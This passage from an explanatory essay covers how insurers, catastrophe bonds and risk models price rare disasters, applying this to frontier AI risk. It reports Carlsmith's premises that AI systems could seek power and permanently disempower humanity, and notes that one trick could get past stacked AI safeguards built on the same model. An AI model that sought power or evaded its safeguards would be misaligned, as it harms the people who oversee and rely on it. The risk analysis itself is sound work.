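Even someone who knew exactly how often large cyberattacks happen would have struggled to calculate an insurer's expected loss from earlier attacks, because insurers' share of the damage varied so widely. Verisk lists twelve cyber events since 1999 that did at least $500 million of damage, including two that did nearly $40 billion each, but only WannaCry and NotPetya cost insurers meaningful sums. Insurers paid between 1% and 2% of WannaCry's estimated $4 billion cost, and about 30% of NotPetya's.

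Cyber insurers' loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and they quickly raised premiums. Trout blames the pandemic. He says companies sent employees home faster than they could secure their networks, and criminals exploited people's fear and their reliance on official announcements, which were easy to fake. He counts the losses as a failure to foresee a pandemic's effects, and points out that loss ratios and premiums later returned to their earlier levels.

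Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, see the same losses as evidence that insurers didn't understand cyber risk. Attackers adapt to new defenses, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones. Schwarcz and Wolff also say that most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry because they can't reliably assess its security.

The timing favors Schwarcz and Wolff's explanation. They date the unexpected surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, and if it began in 2019, the pandemic can't have caused all of it. Ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, was also a familiar danger by then, since WannaCry was ransomware. The later recovery doesn't show which explanation is right, because higher premiums lower the loss ratio whatever caused the claims. The cause hardly matters for inferring a probability from 2019 prices,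 since under both explanations insurers didn't expect the losses.

Loss ratios have since started rising again. *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports figures from the rating agency AM Best showing that the US ratio reached 53% in 2025, its second annual increase. That is still within the usual target range, but prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row.

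### What a good loss ratio can hide

Even a long run of good loss ratios is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. If an insurer collects $100 million a year in premiums and pays $45 million in ordinary claims, its loss ratio is 45% in every year without a catastrophe, even if a catastrophe would cost it $2 billion.

| Annual chance of catastrophe | Long-run loss ratio | Chance of ten years without one | Loss ratio in each of those years |
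|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 65% | 90% | 45% |
| 1 in 25 | 125% | 66% | 45% |

In the second case the insurer will eventually lose far more than it earns, but its accounts will probably look excellent for a decade. Ten good years are only 1.4 times as likely in the first case as in the second.

Cyber insurance may be in a similar position. Trout cites an estimate that a once-in-250-year cyber catastrophe would cause $30 billion in insured losses in the US alone, about nine times what NotPetya cost insurers worldwide.

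Insurers also limit their exposure to such an event. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many exclude state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure, and restrict how much cover they sell. Trout acknowledges that careful exclusions and low limits for catastrophes contribute to the profits. An insurer that excludes the worst attacks can have a good loss ratio without knowing how likely those attacks are.

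### Do insurers price the risks they recognize?

From these cases and the nuclear one, Trout concludes that insurers are good at pricing "known unknowns", meaning risks they recognize but can't measure precisely, but fail badly at "unknown unknowns", which never occurred to them. He puts core damage, large cyberattacks and pandemic deaths in the first group, and the scale of the September 11 attacks and the indirect effects of COVID-19 in the second. Trout (2026) repeats in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers price catastrophic risks well when they cover them knowingly.

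This is plausible, but it is easy to decide after a disaster that nobody had recognized the risk. In his annual letter for 2001, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Berkshire Earnings Hit by Sept. 11th* (2002), Buffett admitted that he had seen the danger of such an attack beforehand and hadn't acted on it. "Predicting rain doesn't count; building arks does," he wrote. Property insurers who believed they had excluded pandemics must have thought of pandemics too.

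A fairer test would use evidence from before the event. One sign is whether the insurer had deliberately charged for the risk.

| Event and type of policy | Had insurers thought of the risk? | Had they charged for it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11, ordinary commercial policies | Some had | No | Record losses |
| COVID-19, life insurance | Yes | Yes | Manageable losses |
| COVID-19, business interruption | Many thought they had excluded it | No | Heavy losses |
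| NotPetya, property policies | Probably, since separate cyber policies existed | No | About $3 billion in claims |
| Ransomware from 2019, cyber policies | Yes | Yes, but too little | High loss ratios and large premium increases |

Three of the five cases here show only that insurers lose money on risks they don't charge for, which is close to a truism. Life insurance supports the stronger claim that insurers who do charge for a risk get the price about right, but ransomware insurance is evidence against it. Nuclear insurance, Trout's best example, gives the claim mixed support, because the insurers' figure fits the record up to 1979 much better than the record since.

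*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophes more carefully, into those nobody has imagined, those someone has imagined but nobody has seen, and those that have already happened. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios, which would move risks out of the first group, and that a separate team of underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each.

Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers how much they would pay if it happened. The 2024 scenario was a car bomb that spread radioactive cesium over Atlanta. The 2026 scenario was an attack on data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, for which the insurers surveyed reported $14.6 billion in losses, $12.9 billion of it from cyber policies. Insurers can estimate these losses in detail, but they don't have to estimate the probability of the attack.

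Recognizing a risk can also make insurers stop covering it. Trout expects that insurers who became aware of catastrophic AI risks would write new exclusions. Buffett thought a nuclear attack on New York could have caused $1 trillion or more in insured damage and destroyed most of the US insurance industry. He wanted the government to cover terrorism on that scale. Greater awareness of the largest risks may therefore leave analysts with no price to study.

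### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds make it possible to compare a calculated probability with a market price on the same contract. They mostly cover natural disasters, for which computer models estimate the expected loss.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) explains how catastrophe bonds work and proposes similar bonds for AI. An insurer or government that wants cover sets up a special-purpose company, which sells bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets as collateral. The insurer or government makes regular payments to the investors, much like an insurance premium. If a specified disaster occurs, the company gives some or all of the collateral to the insurer or government, and the investors lose that money. Otherwise, the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

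The contract has to define the disaster, and this definition is called the trigger. A parametric trigger depends on physical measurements, such as a storm's air pressure and path, so the payment comes quickly but may not match the damage. An index trigger depends on losses across a whole industry. Other bonds pay according to the insurance buyer's own losses, so the payment matches the damage better but takes longer.

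To estimate the expected loss, a modeling firm simulates thousands of possible years and calculates the average share of their money that investors would lose. Suppose that investors lose all their money to storms in 100 of 10,000 simulated years and half of it in another 200. The expected loss is (100 × 1 + 200 × 0.5) / 10,000, or 2% a year. If investors demand 8% a year on top of the interest from the collateral, the risk multiple is 8 / 2, or 4. Reading the 8% as a probability would overstate the modeled chance of any loss (3%) by a factor of 2.7 and the modeled chance of a total loss (1%) by a factor of 8.

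AI Frontiers cites historical data from Artemis, a publication that tracks these bonds, showing multiples of roughly 2 to 5, with higher multiples for new or poorly modeled risks. The article's formula adds the expected loss again after multiplying, so its multiple of 4 would be 5 by the definition used here. At a price of 8%, multiples of 2 to 5 imply an expected loss of 1.6% to 4%.

Risk loads of the size seen in catastrophe bonds can't explain the gap between the insurers' 1973 price for a $25 million nuclear accident and the Reactor Safety Study. Even a multiple of 5 is far below the 50 or more needed to reconcile the two.

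Investors usually know the modeled expected loss when they decide what to pay, so their price isn't an independent estimate of the risk. A multiple of 4 could mean that they accept the model's expected loss of 2% and want a large reward for bearing the risk, or that they expect to lose 4% and want a smaller reward. The higher multiples for poorly modeled risks suggest that investors' distrust of the model raises the price, but a single bond's price isn't enough to tell by how much.

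### When the price moves and the risk doesn't

Multiples also change over time. After a costly hurricane season, investors have less money to put at risk and may demand a higher return, even if the modeled chance of another hurricane is unchanged. If the price of the 2% bond rises from 8% to 12%, its multiple rises from 4 to 6. An analyst who still used 4 would wrongly conclude that the expected loss had risen from 2% to 3%.

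This effect can be large. After September 11, subway operators were paying several times more for property insurance against the same fires. The effect can also fade quickly. In November 2001, Buffett described large amounts of new capital entering the insurance business and predicted that high prices would almost certainly end within a year.

Prices can move in the opposite direction from losses, as they have in US cyber insurance. Premiums were roughly 3.1 times actual claims in 2017, when the loss ratio was 32.4%, and 1.9 times in 2025, when it was 53%. Someone who judged the danger of cyberattacks only by falling prices would have missed the rise in claims relative to premiums.

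Some of the price increase after a disaster may be justified. A storm or attack can reveal a flaw in a risk model, and investors would be right to allow for it until the modelers correct it. The price also reflects the shortage of capital, and separating the two effects takes data on many bonds over many years.

### Jamaica's bond

In 2024 Jamaica had a catastrophe bond with a parametric trigger that would pay up to $150 million after a sufficiently severe hurricane. Hurricane Beryl destroyed large parts of the island that summer but did not meet the trigger, so the bond paid nothing. Hurricane Melissa, a category 5 storm, met it in October 2025, and investors faced losing their entire $150 million, as Bloomberg's *Catastrophe Bonds Absorb ‘Black Swan’ Event Dealt by Melissa* (2025) describes.

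This bond's price could at best have measured the probability of a payout, which is lower than the probability of a disastrous hurricane in Jamaica. Two such hurricanes struck in two seasons, and only one triggered a payout.

One payout is also weak evidence about whether a model or a price was closer to the true probability. For example, a bond with the same history might have a modeled 2% annual chance of total loss and a price of 8%. The chance of no payout in the first year and a total loss in the second is 2.0% if the model is right and 7.4% if the true annual chance is 8%, so this history favors the higher figure by almost four to one.

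But Jamaica's bond attracted attention because it paid out, and Bloomberg describes a total loss as rare. The $150 million payout was less than 0.3% of the $55 billion market. If that had been the market's only loss in a year, investors as a group would have lost much less than even a 1% expected loss implies. A fair test would compare modeled and actual losses for every bond, including those that ended without a storm.

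## Fault trees and scenario models for frontier AI

A catastrophe bond depends on a modeling firm that can calculate how often to expect the disaster. Nobody can do that for frontier AI by counting past catastrophes, so researchers have returned to the engineers' approach of breaking the disaster into steps. Their top events range from AI systems permanently disempowering humanity to the annual cost of ransomware attacks on small companies.

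### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published one of the best-known early estimates, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It has only six premises, which together would mean a catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
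| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still seem worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

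In a fault tree, this would be one AND gate with six inputs. Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15%, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%, is enough to double the product.

The first four premises in the table together give an estimate for a smaller disaster, a 13.5% chance of damage above about $1 trillion by 2070. Spread evenly over 49 years, that is 0.3% a year, or about 1 in 340, compared with 0.1% a year for the full chain of premises. The even spread is a simplification, because the risk is close to zero until someone builds the systems described in the first premise.

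Critics object that long chains of premises push estimates down. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any single step a probability near 100%, even when one is warranted. If the right probability for each of six premises is 95%, their product is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each of them 80% gets 26%. Forecasters may also forget to estimate each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The third premise, for example, is that safe systems are hard to build, and if it is true, the later premises should be more likely.

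Averaging the probability of each premise separately can make the problem worse. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a pessimistic view, on which each of the six premises has a 90% chance of being true, and an optimistic one, on which each has a 30% chance. Averaging premise by premise gives 60% for each, and so a 5% chance that all six are true. Calculating the chance that all six are true under each view, and then averaging, gives 27%.

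The reply is that multiplication is correct if each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so the remedy is better probabilities. The bias can also make the estimate too high. If someone describes survival as requiring six separate successes, the same cautious 80% for each implies a 74% chance of disaster. Separate steps also let critics say which number they reject. The objection is a good reason to check a long chain against a shorter one, but it provides no way to work out how much to raise the result.

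The estimate may also be low because Carlsmith's chain follows only one route to catastrophe, a problem familiar from reactor studies. It leaves out people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance, and each omitted route would add to the total.

### What differs from a reactor

Carlsmith had to judge all six probabilities himself, whereas a reactor analyst can look up how often pumps fail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why AI systems lack components with known failure rates. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine the failure rates of those parts, but nobody can yet divide a neural network this way. Further training and new releases also change how a system behaves, so a failure rate measured for one version may not apply to the next.

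Many AI scenarios also involve an adversary. The Reactor Safety Study could leave out sabotage, but an analyst who models AI misuse has to estimate how often people will attempt it, because the attempt is the initiating event. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers also respond to what defenders do, so models based on past attacks go out of date quickly. Strengthening one defense can lead attackers to target another, whereas strengthening a valve doesn't make a pump more likely to fail.

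Common-cause failures may also be more serious. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, have a second model screen the requests, and have a third check the answers. If all three come from the same underlying model, one trick may get past all of them. If each safeguard fails 1 time in 100 and 10% of failures have a shared cause, all three fail together about 1 time in 1,000, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The shared fraction is hard to estimate even for reactor pumps, and AI safeguards have no comparable failure record.

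Dependence between steps can also help attackers. In their report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues note that an AI model that is useful for one step of an attack is probably useful for others. If a new model raises the chance of success at each of five steps from 50% to 70%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 3% to 17%. Most current risk models still treat their inputs as independent, partly because accounting for dependence is so laborious. Five inputs have 10 pairs that could be correlated, and ten inputs have 45.

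The nuclear studies left out important accidents, and such omissions are harder to avoid with frontier AI. Rasmussen's team could limit its search to ways of melting the core, but no single event is common to every serious harm a general-purpose AI system could cause.

The systems also change faster than anyone can collect data on them. The independent evaluator METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which mostly involve software. At that rate, fifteen months of records would mix systems whose task lengths differ by up to a factor of about eighteen.

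### Probabilistic risk assessment in bands

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment keep the structure of probabilistic risk assessment but abandon precise probabilities. They have turned their framework into a workbook that assessors follow from a list of hazards to a report card.

Assessors start from the system's characteristics, which the framework calls aspects, instead of from well-known disaster scenarios. The aspects fall into four groups: capabilities, knowledge of particular subjects, "affordances" (the tools and access the system has), and the areas of society it could affect. For each aspect, assessors consider whether a harm would be impossible without it and how it combines with others. They also consider what could go wrong if the system does a task well and if it does it badly. For example, a system that writes excellent code could help a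 criminal, while one that writes poor code could leave flaws in a hospital's software.

Next, assessors trace the path between each aspect and a harm in both directions. Working forward from a capability to its consequences resembles an event tree, and working backward from a harm to what made it possible resembles a fault tree. Doing both gives assessors a second chance to notice a missing step.

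They then place the likelihood and severity of each path in bands, typically spanning a factor of ten. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) quote the formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a dangerous capability, a 4% chance that someone would misuse it within a year, and a 10% chance that the misuse would cause the harm. The probability of the harm is then 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.002 a year, which falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

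Bands avoid false precision, but they can hide large differences in risk. If assessors know each of the three factors only to within a tenfold range, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. Engineers and insurers in the 1970s disagreed about reactor risk by a factor of 10 to 100, which is only one or two bands. Bands also make it hard to add up paths. Ten separate paths that each have a 1 in 2,000 chance all belong in the band below 1 in 1,000, but together they have a chance of about 1 in 200.

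The systematic search makes assessors less likely to consider only the disasters they have already read about. It can't guarantee a complete list, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving a generous margin for risks nobody has foreseen. Murray and colleagues think such a thorough search could also leave assessors with an overwhelming number of scenarios.

### From hacking tests to dollars of damage

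Murray works at SaferAI, a research organization that chose to model a few scenarios in more detail. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) cover nine kinds of cyberattack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each model has the same basic form:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

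The team chose the nine models by combining types of attacker, target and method, then dropping combinations that were unrealistic or too similar to others. It also dropped those in which it expected AI to make a negligible difference, so the models can't show how often AI helps attackers in general.

To estimate an attack's chance of success, the team broke it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' tactics. They joined the necessary steps with an AND gate, because an attack succeeds only if all of them do, and used an OR gate where any of several techniques would work. They decided against building full attack trees, the cybersecurity version of fault trees, because computer networks differ too much for any one network to represent the rest, and because a full tree would have needed more probabilities than experts could supply.

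The team first estimated the damage in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, it assumed 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these gives $102 million a year. Most of the $0.8 million is the cost of recovery. The rest is the average ransom per victim, assuming that 30% of victims pay and that a typical payment is $550,000.

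The team checked this bottom-up result against actual ransom payments. Its figures imply that the 10 groups, with about 100 members in total, collect around $20 million a year. At the same rate per person, the roughly 3,000 people thought to do this kind of work would collect $600 million. The data company Chainalysis counted $813 million of ransom payments worldwide in 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but it tests only the ransoms, and errors in the separate factors could cancel out.

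The next step was to estimate how AI changes each factor. The team used two collections of hacking tests: Cybench, which has 40 competition-style puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 vulnerabilities from real software. It ranked the tests by difficulty and picked five from each collection. Experts then estimated each factor, assuming that criminals had an AI system able to solve every test up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. After discussing their answers, they estimated again.

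This was a lot of work for one scenario. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates per round, one for each combination of ten factors and five levels of difficulty. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. One gave a value a third as large as the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

An earlier paper on the approach, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of expert judgment as a precedent. That precedent is only partly reassuring because the commission's experts disagreed widely even about earthquakes, which have a long historical record.

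For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the human experts with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different specialists. On the ransomware scenario, where both kinds of estimate exist, the AI model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and in some cases the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage was more than ten times the AI model's. For some factors, the AI model even estimated that a more capable system would provide less help than a weaker one. The experts at the workshop also worried that an AI model used to estimate AI risk may share the flaws of the systems it assesses.

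### How the estimates become a result

A computer then turned each set of answers into a probability distribution. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the team used a distribution whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an expert thinks there are most likely 10 groups of attackers, but possibly as few as 5 or as many as 60, the mean is 17.5. Multiplying the experts' most likely values would therefore understate the expected damage whenever the ranges extend further above those values than below them.

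Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation took its estimates for every factor from a single expert. This avoids the averaging problem in chains like Carlsmith's because it keeps a pessimist's high estimates together and an optimist's low ones together. It doesn't help if all the experts make the same mistake.

The output is a probability distribution for expected annual damage, which gives the chance that expected damage exceeds a chosen amount. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in late 2025 raised the expected damage. Systems able to solve all the tests raised it further. None of the four factors was the main cause across all the scenarios.

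In the other two scenarios, espionage by governments and ransomware attacks on large companies, the 2025 systems appeared to lower the damage. One reason given in the AI model's output was that unreliable tools would slow attackers down. Some of the reduction is probably an artifact, because the AI model's ranges tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the mean even where the best guess had hardly changed.

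In every scenario, the models assume that attackers can use AI without any working safeguards and that defenders don't improve in response, which both raise the estimates. The models also leave out completely new kinds of attack, which lowers the total. As with the Reactor Safety Study, it is hard to say whether the overall estimate is too high or too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

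The 2025 results also describe systems that are now old. The best scores the team used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The estimates for systems that can solve every test are probably closer to the present situation, but the experts disagreed most about those estimates.

None of this estimates the chance of a catastrophe, which is a more basic limitation. The $102 million in expected ransomware damage comes from about 128 successful attacks a year, each costing less than $1 million. A 1 in 100 annual chance of a single $10 billion attack would produce almost the same expected damage but pose a very different problem for an insurer or a government. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, extreme losses need a separate model, because experts struggle to account for them when estimating an average.

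GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* comes closer to estimating such a loss. Its top event is at least one attack in 2026 by a self-spreading, data-destroying program that causes $10 billion or more in damage, about as much as NotPetya caused in 2017. The researchers divided the risk into attackers' ability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage, and surveyed a small group of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters. The group's median estimate of the chance of such an attack roughly tripled when they assumed that AI made the hardest technical step widely achievable. Their median estimate of expected annual damage also rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

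This estimate is conditional, and an insurer would need an unconditional one. If the chance of an attack is p without the new capability and 3p with it, and the capability has a chance q of becoming widely available, then the overall chance is (1 − q) × p + q × 3p, or p × (1 + 2q). With q at 10%, the risk rises by a fifth, and with q at 50%, it doubles. Tests of a model's abilities can help estimate q, but GovAI's survey is too small to establish p or the threefold increase.

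### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

Developers mostly need to decide whether a system is too dangerous to release, which they can't do from a figure for annual damage alone. Most large developers have published thresholds at which they promise extra safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds for cyberattacks and found that they generally contain no explicit probabilities. Most describe what a model can do, with undefined qualifiers such as "meaningful" or "significant".

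A few thresholds include numbers. The developer Magic refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. xAI defines a catastrophic misuse as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and California's SB 53 uses a similar definition with 50 deaths instead of 100. These figures specify how large the disaster must be but not how often it may happen. US aviation rules specify both. According to Murray, Barrett and colleagues' paper on methods, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

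Jackson and colleagues propose calculating the missing probability with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow runs from a quantity to something it influences. Each node has a table giving the probabilities of its possible values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. When evidence fixes the value of one node, a computer updates the probabilities of the others.

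A hypothetical network has two nodes. The first gives a 30% chance that a new AI model can match an expert at writing phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. If it can, the second gives a 60% chance that successful phishing will double within a year. If it can't, the chance is 10%. The overall chance of a doubling is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 25%. If a test then shows that the model can match an expert, the chance rises to 60%. The network can also be used to infer a cause from its effect. If phishing doubles before anyone has tested the model, the chance that the model can match an expert rises from 30% to (0.3 × 0.6) / 0.25, or 72%.

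Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees, which they consider too static for AI. This overstates the difference a little, because reactor analysts routinely recalculate their fault trees when a pump breaks. The real advantages of a Bayesian network are that analysts can use it to infer causes from an outcome and that it can show explicitly how those causes depend on one another. SaferAI's models are also simple Bayesian networks, in which the hacking-test score influences many of the other nodes. They therefore capture some of the dependence between steps that simply multiplying the steps' probabilities would miss.

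Analysts can combine expert opinion with test results by treating the opinion as a small set of data. Suppose an expert puts an attack's chance of success at 30% and is about as confident as someone who has watched ten attempts. That opinion counts as 3 successes in 10. If testers then succeed in 8 of 10 real attempts, the new estimate is 11 in 20, or 55%. Johnson and Ma similarly added half an event to the data on power failures at reactors, but the expert's ten imaginary attempts influence the estimate much more.

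Phishing is the main example in the paper. Its nodes include how realistic the messages are, how well attackers can tailor them to a victim, how much of the work AI can automate and how many attacks occur. There is good evidence for some nodes. In one experiment, people clicked on links in 54% of messages from a fully automated system. The rate was the same for messages by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing. A click doesn't always lead to a loss, so the network also needs a probability that the attacker gains something from it.

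As networks grow, they quickly need more probabilities than the data can supply. A node with two possible values and five such nodes pointing to it needs 32 conditional probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they have trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. No calculation can set the threshold for intolerable risk. Jackson and colleagues consider that a decision for society, and note that most people exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks have little control over the risk.

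### What the experts agreed on and what regulators ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to do both risk modeling and risk estimation with "state of the art" methods, but it doesn't define the term. The 22 experts at the workshop, who came from AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance, had no agreed definition either. Ziosi and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to existing standards for managing AI risk, most of which predate general-purpose systems.

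Workshop participants agreed that test scores show whether a capability exists but are a poor measure of how likely or harmful its use would be. They wanted tests designed for particular scenarios. They also generally agreed that analysts should make updates when a new model or kind of attack appears or an assumption fails, as well as on a fixed schedule.

Participants also leaned toward using several risk models instead of one. Two models may give different estimates of annual damage but still rank the same safeguard as most effective, which is often enough to decide where to spend money. Jackson and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where averaging several models gives better-calibrated probabilities. But forecasters can check their models against the weather every day, and AI risk models that use the same experts and hacking tests may give similar results only because they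 share the same errors.

Participants suggested that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds on risk, because each model covers only some scenarios. A lower bound can show that a risk is large enough to need attention, but not that a system is safe, which a developer needs to establish before releasing it.

Open questions included which kind of diagram suits which risk, how detailed a model should be, and whether good general forecasters or AI models can stand in for specialists. The hardest was how to test a model of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the same problem before Three Mile Island. Near misses at reactors later helped somewhat, but near misses with AI are poorly recorded. Reports of cyberattacks, for example, often omit whether the attackers used AI.

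Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. In a controlled experiment, researchers could give some novices an AI system and others none, then compare how often each group completes one step of a simulated attack. The result could confirm or correct one probability in the chain. The experiment would not measure how many people would attempt a real attack, and it would need repeating as new AI systems appeared.

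## What insurers charge for AI catastrophe, and what they exclude

An insurer that covered AI developers against catastrophe would have to price the harms these risk models describe. As of late 2026, most insurers are avoiding that. The only published price for such cover is a range that one researcher heard from insurers in conversation.

### From silence to exclusion

Until recently most business insurance didn't mention AI, so a company whose AI system did harm could claim under a policy written for something else. According to Trout, a developer's general liability insurance might pay if an AI agent built into a machine injured someone, and its technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers faulty work by technology companies, might pay if an agent put a bug in a client's software. Courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favor, and brokers generally expect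 existing policies to cover most of the harms seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots.

Some policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so they may cover losses it causes. Insurers call this "silent AI", after the silent cyber cover that cost them heavily in 2017. The premium for such a policy includes no separate charge for AI, so an analyst can't use it to infer the probability of an AI catastrophe.

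Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from liability policies. According to the law firm Fenwick, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in January 2026 for general liability policies. The newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence reports that it removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for some other kinds of liability insurance, which applies to any claim that arises from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI.

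US insurers generally need approval from state regulators to change the wording of their policies. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked to exclude AI from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Allen (2026) warns that this retreat could slow AI adoption and proposes four government measures to build up the market.

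The insurance broker Marsh also objects to broad exclusions. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned in October of "real confusion and uncertainty". His colleague Nick Studer said that AI mostly changes risks insurers already cover, and that nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. For example, if a criminal uses AI to write the email that lets ransomware into a hospital, the hospital and its insurer could argue for years over whether AI caused the damage. Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has a reason to oppose exclusions. But a large broker also sees many claims, and Doyle said there had been "very limited claim activity to date", so insurers seem to be excluding AI mainly because they fear future losses.

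Most of those losses are not catastrophes. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives biased hiring, discriminatory credit decisions and medical misdiagnoses as examples. Most policies already excluded the largest disasters. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and these exclusions apply whether or not AI is involved. Insurers also cap what they pay for a single error. With a $5 million limit per claim, a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits costs the insurer at most $5 million. The new exclusions therefore reveal very little about how likely insurers think an AI catastrophe is.

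A post for the Institute for Law & AI lists four start-ups that, by contrast, offer dedicated AI cover or help insurers price it: the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. Trout says insurers usually enter a new market by selling small or limited policies, then using the claims to judge whether the price is right. That can work for chatbot errors, which are frequent and cheap, but not for a catastrophe, because the first claim could ruin the insurer.

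### Anthropic's warning to investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI developer, made a rare public statement about its own insurance in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its planned sale of shares. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company also says its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

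Anthropic's warning about capacity concerns the size of a loss, not its probability, so it should not be treated as an estimate of the risk. Anthropic could have written the same sentence whether it thought the chance of such an incident was 1 in 20 or 1 in a million. Companies also list remote dangers along with likely ones, because investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, points out that this filing even includes "existential risks to humanity".

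A loss would have to be very large to exceed what insurers can cover for familiar risks. Trout finds that the largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions of dollars. A company might get as much as $20 billion of cover by combining several policies, which is twice the damage in GovAI's computer-worm scenario. Insurers offer much less cover for AI.

The filing also shows how a developer can suffer a large loss without any catastrophe. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance didn't fully cover. Anthropic has also promised some compensation with no upper limit. If an insurer covered a developer against every kind of claim, much of the premium would be for claims like these, so no one could use the premium to estimate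 the chance of a disaster.

### The one published price

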